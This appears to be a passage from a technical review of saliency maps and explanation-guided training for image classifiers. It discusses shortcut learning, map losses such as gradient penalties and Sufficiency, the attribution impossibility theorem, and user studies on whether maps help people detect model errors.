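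*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation model to divide a photograph into segments, and the network processes a rectangular crop around each one separately. The network then compares the crops with learned examples, called prototypes, and classifies the photograph by the closest matches. Nothing outside a crop can affect that crop's match, but the network can still rely on the background because some crops show mainly background and training doesn't penalise their use.

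ProtoMask classified 73.0% of bird photographs correctly. ProtoPNet, the earlier design it builds on, reached 68.6% with photographs cropped to the bird and 63.5% without cropping. ProtoMask's maps covered 43% of the bird on average, about twice as much as those of any other network in the comparison, but this partly reflects the size of the crops. Its prototypes were much less consistent, corresponding to the same part of the bird in only 6% of cases, compared with at least 31% for the other networks. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the segmentation model, which divides similar birds in different ways.

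### Rewarding a map

Current vision-language models write out a chain of reasoning before answering a question about a picture. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) guides such a model with a reward instead of a map loss. The model produces eight responses to each question. A response can earn up to one point each for a correct answer, the right format, and the share of its map that falls inside a box around the relevant part of the picture. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

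This avoids second-order gradients, because the reward is just a number and training never differentiates the map. The map also takes little computation, because generating the response already produces all the values it needs. It adds up what each image patch contributes to the words of the answer through attention, by way of the words of the reasoning. It leaves out indirect effects, such as those that pass through the layers between attention steps. Even so, in deletion and insertion tests, a related map for single words did about as well as the best of six other methods, or better.

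The training used 8,080 questions with boxes. The table shows results for the larger of two models, with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Share of map inside the box | Highest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of reasoning | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for answer and format | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then all three rewards | 30.1% | 38.6% |

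The map reward accounts for a little under half of the total rise in the share. It also improved the average score on nine sets of test questions by 1.5%, compared with training on only the other two rewards. When Gong and colleagues used the map reward alone, without feedback on whether the model's answers were right, the average was only 0.6% below that of the full method. This suggests that using the right part of the picture and answering correctly often go together.

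The share of the map inside the box measures plausibility, because it compares the map with a region that people chose. The researchers describe it as a measure of faithful reasoning, but the model could earn the reward by mentioning whatever is in the box, even if it had reached its answer in another way.

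## Does guidance change the model's behaviour or only its map?

A network can reach a low map loss by dropping the shortcut, but it can also keep the shortcut in a form that the map doesn't show. Suppose s is the brightness of a hospital marker, 0 if the marker is absent and 1 if it is present, and a small ReLU network adds this to its class score:

g(s) = 2 × ReLU(s − 0.25) − 2 × ReLU(s − 0.75)

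The marker raises the score by 1. But g is flat around s = 0 and s = 1, so the derivative with respect to the marker is 0 in every training picture. A penalty on that derivative is therefore also 0 and does nothing to remove the marker's influence during training.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in a small trained network with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. With a penalty on the irrelevant input's gradient, the boundary between the classes ran in the right direction at every training point but curved between them, so the predicted class still depended on that input. A strong penalty on large weights straightened the boundary, but smoothing a whole network this way can also weaken its response to the relevant evidence.

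### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how often guidance moves the map without changing the decision. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs, at random sizes, angles and positions. The task is to name the item, and each picture comes with an exact mask of it. In three versions of the data, a shortcut also points to the right answer:

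- a coloured square in the top left corner
- the kind of photograph in the background
- a colour cast over the whole picture

The shortcut matches the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. One test set keeps the same proportion. In the other, the shortcut is random and matches in 10% of pictures. With the 95% training set, a network that used only the shortcut would score 95% on the first test set and 10% on the second.

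The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 that had already learned from ImageNet. They used four training objectives. Two of them alter the pictures:

- Sufficiency: classify the clothing correctly when an even background replaces everything else.
- Uncertainty: give all ten classes the same probability when a disc covers the clothing.

The other two are map losses. They take the absolute values of the gradient and scale them to add up to 1:

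- Invariance: the share of the map outside the clothing.
- Alignment: 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the mask.

Like the L1 loss, Alignment is lowest when the map fills the whole object evenly.

Four measures then distinguish changes in the model's behaviour from changes in its map alone. The first is accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts. The second is foreground preference, which is accuracy on pictures that contain only the clothing minus accuracy on pictures that contain only the shortcut. The third is the share of attribution inside the clothing, for six attribution methods. The fourth is a faithfulness score based on removing pixels, which is high if the prediction changes quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first.

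### What each objective changed

Ordinary training made models rely on the shortcut, as intended. As the shortcut became more reliable, accuracy rose on the test set that preserved it and fell on the one that didn't, most of all with the coloured square and the colour cast.

Sufficiency helped most. It raised average accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points, with the clearest gains for the coloured square and for strongly correlated backgrounds. In the same cases, the networks became better at classifying the clothing alone and relied less on the shortcut. The map losses raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Uncertainty rarely helped, and no objective made a noteworthy difference when the training data had no shortcut.

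For the maps, the order was reversed, with Invariance and Alignment raising the average share of attribution inside the clothing by up to 14 points and Sufficiency raising it much less. Part of this result follows from the definitions, because for gradient maps the Invariance loss is 1 minus the share that the test measures, apart from a small difference in which class the map explains. The improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients, but only weakly to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the picture. If the network had largely stopped using the background, the maps from these last three methods should have improved more, although their coarser patches and segments may obscure some of the change.

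Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it directly. A saliency map's agreement with the mask is reasonable evidence of what an ordinary network uses, but much weaker evidence when the network was trained to produce that agreement.

The reported accuracy gains are probably a little too high for every objective, because the researchers trained with five values of the weight λ and reported the one with the best accuracy on the random-shortcut test set itself. Any inflation from this choice matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8.

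### Why faithfulness didn't follow

None of the objectives reliably improved the faithfulness score. For ResNet-18 with backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. Similarly, training with all four objectives on the strongest coloured square raised accuracy, foreground preference and the share of attribution inside the clothing, but lowered the faithfulness score.

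The researchers suggest that guidance changed the map more than the behaviour. A network that still partly relies on the square would then have a map that marks mostly the coat. This would explain the lower score, but the score could also fall without any map becoming less accurate. When a network depends on a small square, removing the square changes its answer, so a map that marks the square scores very well. If the network instead recognises a coat by its sleeves, collar and hem, it may keep its answer after losing several of these pixels, and even a correct map then gets a lower score.

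The fill colour may also contribute. The main test replaces removed pixels with the average colour, and Sufficiency trains the network on pictures with the same fill, so that network may tolerate missing pixels better than the ordinary one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers reached similar conclusions when they added noise to the pixels instead.

### Shortcuts that cover the whole picture

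Sufficiency helped much less against the colour cast. The square and the background lie outside the clothing, so a mask can remove them, but a colour cast also tints the clothing. A picture that shows only a tinted coat still reveals the label through its colour.

Map losses have the same blind spot. Imagine a network that locates the clothing, ignores its shape and averages the colour of its n pixels:

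f(x) = (1/n) × Σ xᵢ over the pixels of the clothing

If we treat the location as fixed, every derivative is 1/n inside the clothing and 0 outside. The Invariance and Alignment losses are then both 0, their best possible value, although the network uses only the shortcut. A region annotation shows where the evidence should be, and here the colour and the shape are in the same place.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a network on coloured digits, with one colour for each digit. It classified every training picture correctly but only 23% of test pictures, in which the colours no longer matched the digits. When it mistook a zero for a nine because of the zero's colour, the Grad-CAM map correctly marked the zero.

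CLEVR-Hans3 is a set of artificial scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. One class always contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and in the training pictures the cube is always grey. Guiding a convolutional network with masks of the relevant objects visibly improved its saliency maps, but accuracy on test scenes with other colours only rose from 70.3% to 70.8%. On a larger version with seven classes, the same guidance raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

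Stammer and colleagues got better results with a different kind of feedback, which specified the object properties that mattered. They gave it to a model that first lists each object's shape, size, colour and material, then classifies the scene from that list. The model's accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. This method requires a model that lists object properties and a person who knows which ones are irrelevant.

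A model can also take a shortcut by ignoring a relation between objects. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained such a model in *GridVQA-X*. For a question like "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?", every red square in the training picture is left of the circle, so the model can count all the red squares. The model first learned to draw boxes around the objects named in the question, which is a form of region guidance, though not a loss on a saliency map. It then answered every question correctly on pictures like those it was trained on. When the researchers added red squares in the wrong places, its accuracy fell to 49% overall and to 8% on one type of question with two reference objects.

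The maps did little to reveal the shortcut. One method, MultiSHAP, put 69% of its attribution on the relevant objects for the model with the shortcut and 62% for a model that had learned the spatial relations, so the model with the shortcut scored higher on plausibility.

### X-rays from two hospitals

The separation between behaviour and maps also appears in medical images. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) built two X-ray tasks, each with a shortcut that reverses at test time. The first task is to recognise an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the healthy patients come from one hospital and 90% of the sick ones from another, and the test data swap the hospitals. The second task is to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut is whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from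 back to front.

They compared several ways of using annotations with a ResNet-18:

- Masked training shuffles all the pixels outside the annotation.
- ActDiff shows the network both the full picture and the shuffled version, and penalises the difference between its internal activations.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell from the activations which version the first network has seen, while the first learns to prevent this.
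- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the annotation.
- Right for the Right Reasons is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

The table shows AUC and IoU, each averaged over ten networks. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, and IoU measures how much its gradient maps overlap with the annotations.

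| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Masked training gave the best AUC for the heart, although its maps matched the annotations slightly less well than the ordinary network's did. For pneumonia, GradMask gave the most plausible maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues conclude that better maps and better predictions are only loosely connected, and they doubt that a saliency map can show whether a network relies on a shortcut.

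Some of the gains for pneumonia are less impressive than they look. An AUC of 0.20 means that the ordinary network relied on the shortcut, which had been reversed, so a network that ignored the image would score higher, at 0.50. The masked networks reached 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.16. When the training data had no shortcut, they scored 0.50 and ordinary networks scored 0.76, so the masked networks had apparently learned very little about pneumonia. ActDiff's score of 0.68 is more convincing, but it too did worse than ordinary training when there was no shortcut. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons did almost as well as ordinary training in that situation, which is an advantage when nobody knows whether the data contain a shortcut.

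Masked training may produce poor maps because the network never sees the real surroundings of the annotated region, so it doesn't learn to connect them with the label or to ignore them. Filters that it developed inside the annotation can then respond to similar patterns elsewhere in a complete picture. In one artificial task, the network had to count crosses, and a small box in the corner revealed the answer. Networks trained with masking generalised well, but their maps still marked the box.

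The annotations were also too crude to isolate the shortcut. The heart annotation was a large circle in the middle of every X-ray, and differences between hospitals can affect the pixels inside it. The researchers acknowledge this and caution that they used small datasets and extreme shifts.

### Do the annotations matter at all?

Guidance can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the regions it points to. Selvaraju and colleagues used human attention data to make a visual question-answering model less dependent on typical answers. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with useless annotations. Without guidance, the model answered 40.1% of the test questions correctly. Guidance raised this to 48.2% with the human data, 48.0% with annotations marking irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random annotations.

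Guidance also lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. Shrestha and colleagues infer that the added loss term merely disturbed the model's memory of which answers were common. A penalty that pushed all answer scores towards zero, applied to only 1% of the training data, worked equally well at 48.9%. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that the object detectors in these experiments often miss the relevant information, and that guidance works much better when the model's input contains it.

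*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) therefore included random annotations as a control. It introduced the combination of objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later separated. The table shows the method's accuracy on three sets of questions whose typical answers differ from those in training.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random objects hidden, no annotations | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
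| VisFIS, correct annotations | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Random annotations now made the model worse, so the gain depended on annotating the right regions. On CLEVR-XAI, Alignment on its own added 4.8 points and Sufficiency on its own added 4.1. Hiding random objects added 2.3 points, so more than half of Sufficiency's gain needed no annotations.

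The fact that a map loss came first need not contradict the clothing experiment, because the shortcut here is different. It lies in the wording of the questions, which masking the picture doesn't change. A loss that makes the answer depend on the relevant object counters this shortcut more directly. The model also receives a list of detected objects instead of pixels, which may make its gradients easier to guide.

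Even here, the model's accuracy didn't come from plausible maps. The rank correlation between its maps and the annotations was 0.29 after ordinary training, 0.37 with Alignment alone and 0.23 with the full method, which answered the most questions correctly. Ying and colleagues also sorted about four million predictions by how faithful their maps were. Among the most faithful maps, the model was right about 90% of the time when the map agreed fully with the annotation and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

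### When map losses do help

Map losses have produced large gains when the shortcut was strong and easy to locate. Heo and colleagues placed each MNIST digit beside a block whose colour revealed the label, then gave the block a wrong colour in the test pictures. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy, and adding a gradient penalty on the block raised it to 72.5%. Training against the most harmful small changes to the block reached 67.6%, and combining the two methods reached 96.9%. Guidance with the Energy loss also reduced but did not eliminate the background's influence on the classification of Waterbirds pictures.

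The benefit was more mixed on photographs of skin. About half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and none of the cancers did. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. The ordinary network had probably classified some cancers correctly because they had no patch. Combining the penalty with altered pictures gave a better balance, with 69.6% accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers.

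A good target for the map can come from physics instead of human judgement. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface moves under load. The stress around the tip follows a known formula, so they could calculate the informative area and guide Grad-CAM++ maps towards it. For comparison, they guided the maps of other networks towards the corners of the picture. The table shows averages for ten networks of each kind. Reliability is the share of pictures from an unfamiliar specimen in which the network marked exactly one connected area. A lower deletion score suggests a more faithful map.

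| Target of the map | Reliability | Deletion score before and after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| High-stress area, marked evenly | 0.94 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| High-stress area, fading with the stress | 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.78 | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners, fading | 0.85 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| No guidance | 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.60 |

Both stress targets improved faithfulness and the segmentation of familiar specimens. Only the evenly marked target improved reliability, and the fading one did worse than no guidance. The reliability measure is lenient, since a network that marked a single area in the wrong place would still count as reliable.

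When guidance targeted the corners, the maps shifted there. The networks segmented familiar specimens at least as well as those without guidance, but their deletion scores were worse. Talies and colleagues think that these networks benefited from avoiding noisy measurements along the crack. The corners may contain some information about the crack, but the worse deletion scores suggest that the maps shifted more than the regions the networks relied on.

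Dembinsky and colleagues accept that map losses can work when the target reflects what causes the label. They used artificial images with exact masks and one known shortcut at a time. In real images, a box around an object usually includes some background, which Sufficiency would leave in the picture. They also used only the plain gradient for their map losses, because it had worked best for Ying and colleagues.

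The plain gradient may be part of the problem. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient that they can find when the irrelevant pixels change by up to ε:

penalty = max over changes ξ to the irrelevant pixels of ‖gradient for those pixels at x + ξ‖

For the hospital marker, any ε above 0.25 reaches the sloping part of g, where the derivative is 2. The penalty is no longer 0, and training has to flatten the slope. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for large networks, so the researchers approximate it with random samples, a gradient-based search or a calculated upper limit. They report about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, with annotations needed for only a fifth of the training examples. The clothing experiment did not include this penalty, so a better map loss may improve accuracy more than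 that experiment's small gains suggest.

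## Do saliency maps help people find a model's errors?

Developers often want to know whether a model's output depends on something it should ignore, such as a hospital marker. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that maps from two of the most popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, may be no better than random guessing for answering a version of this question. Experiments with people give more mixed results, and maps clearly helped in a few cases.

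### A limit on Integrated Gradients and SHAP

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Let φⱼ(f) be the score the method gives feature j of a picture x for model f, and let x′ be the baseline.

- Complete: Σ φⱼ(f) = f(x) − f(x′), as with Integrated Gradients. If a method averages over many baselines, as SHAP does, f(x′) is the average output for them.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then φⱼ(f) = φⱼ(fⱼ). Each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

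Suppose a user wants to know whether the output varies when feature j changes by at most δ. The user applies some rule that turns the scores into a "yes" or a "no". Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of correctly answering "yes" for any model that varies in the way the user has in mind. Specificity is its lowest probability of correctly answering "no" for any model that doesn't vary. For every possible rule,

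specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A perfect rule would reach 2. Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin already reaches ½ + ½ = 1.

Four models with a single input show why. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Integrated Gradients or Shapley value | Output between 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | constant |
| f(x) = max(x, 1 − x) | 0 | rises with x |
| f(x) = min(2x, 1) | 1 | constant |
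| f(x) = x | 1 | rises with x |

With one input, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), so the score doesn't depend on the slope near 1. Users therefore can't use the score to tell the first model from the second, since both score 0, or the third from the fourth, since both score 1. Linearity extends the example to whole pictures, because a model can ignore every pixel but one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near x and any score, some model has both. They assume that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do, and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about.

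Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both of the theorem's requirements, and meeting them causes the difficulty. The theorem is therefore narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

### What the theorem leaves open

The plain gradient gives the correct answer for all four models in the table, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always does if the range of changes is small enough. It can fail for larger changes. In the earlier example of a hospital marker that raises the class score by 1, the gradient is 0 both with and without the marker. Integrated Gradients with a marker-free baseline gives the marker a score of 1, which is the amount the class score falls when the marker is removed. The theorem doesn't apply here because the change reaches the baseline. Integrated Gradients can therefore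 measure the effect of removing the marker, at least when that effect simply adds to the effects of the other features.

The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a few unusual networks are enough to make a rule fail, even if it works for nearly all the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but were no better than guessing on images. However, the image tests changed individual pixels, while people usually interpret a map by its larger regions.

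A more reliable approach is to query the model directly by changing the feature and recording the output. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and ε is the smallest effect that counts, then n random changes detect the dependence with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. For ten pixels that may act together, a probability of 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Someone who already suspects the marker can avoid this search by removing the marker and comparing the two outputs.

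*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) automates such experiments. An AI agent writes code to test a classifier, compares the results with a list of hypotheses and revises the list until several experiments support one of them. The agent's instructions include the example of a dog classifier that responds more strongly to white dogs. That bias would be hard to find with a saliency map, because the map would highlight the dog whether its colour or its shape mattered.

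### Shortcuts that maps have revealed

The best-known success is the discovery that a classifier recognised horses partly by a text tag naming the source of the photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe noticing the tag in maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. To confirm that the classifier relied on the tag, they removed it, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a car, the classifier detected a horse. Selvaraju and colleagues' classifier of doctors and nurses is a similar case, since retraining on more balanced pictures supported what its maps had suggested.

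Neither case had a comparison group. Someone who looked through the classifier's mistakes without the maps might also have noticed that it called female doctors nurses. Much of the field has judged new methods by attractive examples, or by scores that don't directly help a person debug a model. A fairer test is whether people learn more from pictures and predictions when maps are added.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures without maps. Some participants saw saliency maps with the first five pictures, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas and had nothing to do with the model.

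The models were an intentionally biased husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background, a classifier for two families of leaves, and an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer in the final round.

| Maps shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
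| Control maps | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions of the husky-or-wolf model's output. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

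The husky-or-wolf result is strong evidence that people can learn about a model's shortcut from saliency maps. The model got half of the examples wrong, so people could not rely only on telling huskies from wolves. The control maps also rule out the explanation that any heatmap would have made people more attentive.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed for the foxes because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map marks the ears of both species, the user still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. Methods were also less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two classes, which fits this explanation. The evidence is limited, though, because the failure involves only one pair of very similar animals.

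Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help people, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the husky-or-wolf task, any map could reveal the shortcut because every picture had a background, but a shortcut such as a hospital tag may appear in only a few pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when users don't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some versions of these tasks, a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked one of the classes.

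The researchers first confirmed which networks used the tag as a shortcut. Adding the tag to a picture from another class changed the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time in the "shortcut" networks and less than 10% of the time in the "normal" ones. They then compared each map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table shows the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps.

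| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they were almost as similar to the ideal map when the network ignored it. For the dogs, the gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal when the network ignored the tag. Dark areas may explain part of the similarity, since two windows full of zeros have an SSIM of 1. Even so, a user who saw the tag highlighted would have little reason to conclude that the network relied on it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, with an SSIM of at most 0.21 for the hand X-rays.

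When an X-ray has no tag, a user would have to notice something odd in the rest of the map. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of normal and shortcut networks for untagged hand X-rays. The SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation, so a user would have seen hardly any sign of the shortcut. It was only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, so their maps did differ.

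A difference of this size doesn't necessarily mean that a network uses a shortcut, because maps from networks without one also differ from one another. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), two networks with the same design and training data had SmoothGrad maps with an average SSIM of only 0.18. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) still argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation for this purpose.

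Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. They tested SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the most influential training pictures, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. The table shows the median ratings.

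| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. The researchers conclude that the other explanations were ineffective. The medians are slightly more favourable to SmoothGrad, whose maps lowered the shortcut model's rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the normal model's. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants had become less sure of the shortcut model when they should have rejected it.

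### When the cue is not in the picture

A network that relies on a shortcut can also make errors when the shortcut is missing. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep, but not in the pictures of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM marked mainly the sheep. It could not have marked the square, because the test picture didn't contain one.

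Their alternative traces the decision back to regions of the training pictures. It has two steps:

1. For a training picture and a test picture, compute how each would change the network's weights in training. The influence score S is the cosine similarity between the two gradients of the loss with respect to the weights.
2. Compute the derivative of S with respect to each pixel of the training picture. The result is a saliency map of the training picture.

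The most influential training picture for the misclassified sheep showed a sheep with the red square, and the map marked the square. In another example, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the training pictures that contributed most to the error showed both animals, and its map marked the dog.

Bacha and George tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures. For each pair, they kept only the highest-scoring 20% of the training picture's pixels, trained the network on the result for one step and measured the change in loss on the test picture. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. The difference was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70% of the pixels.

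The method can therefore find cues that an ordinary map can't show. But the experiment with the red square doesn't establish that people need it. A developer who looked at a few training pictures of sheep would see the square in all of them. A better test would use a cue that is hard to notice in the training pictures, and compare people who have these maps with people who can only browse the pictures.

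### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Someone using a classifier may care more about whether a particular prediction is correct than about the classifier's general behavior. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could judge this in *HIVE* ("Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations"), with 950 participants in 19 studies.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever seems to support an existing belief. However, there was no comparison group without maps, so people might have accepted most of the predictions anyway.

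In the other task, participants saw four maps of the same picture, each for a different class, and had to choose the correct class. The researchers left out the names of the classes so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Grad-CAM maps | Chose the correct class | Chose the class the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, model right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
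| Birds, model wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, model right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, model wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

When the model misclassified a bird, participants could often tell which class it had predicted but not which class was correct. One would expect this from a faithful map, since it shows the evidence for the model's answer whether or not that answer is right. Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with the maps' localisation scores, which measure how well a map matches the annotated object.

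The *HIVE* studies also covered prototype networks such as ProtoPNet. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people had to grade vague qualities too finely, and that the presentation didn't match how these networks reach a decision. The second objection doesn't apply to the Grad-CAM results.

Recent user studies have mostly not tested whether saliency maps help people find a model's errors. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants from 21 countries looked at maps of pictures with at least two objects and guessed which object each map was meant to show. Bhusal and colleagues asked their graduate students whether a map gave enough information to understand the model's decision.

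### Chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared maps from seven methods with the areas that radiologists considered abnormal, for ten common findings. Every method located the findings less well than radiologists did. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes. It located findings better when the model was more confident.

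Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on two sets of X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. For comparison, they averaged all the annotations from the training and validation X-rays into a single map and used it for every patient.

| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
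|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average annotation | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than the average annotation. A doctor would therefore learn no more about the location of the finding from the other seven than from a fixed picture of where it usually occurs. Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained for localisation if the doctor needs the location, though such a network doesn't explain the classifier.

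XRAI also gave the most similar maps when the researchers trained the same kind of network twice, with an SSIM of 0.64 for collapsed lungs and 0.84 for pneumonia. But it failed their weight randomisation test on both datasets, so some of that consistency probably comes from the way it divides images into segments. Low consistency isn't always a fault, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence.

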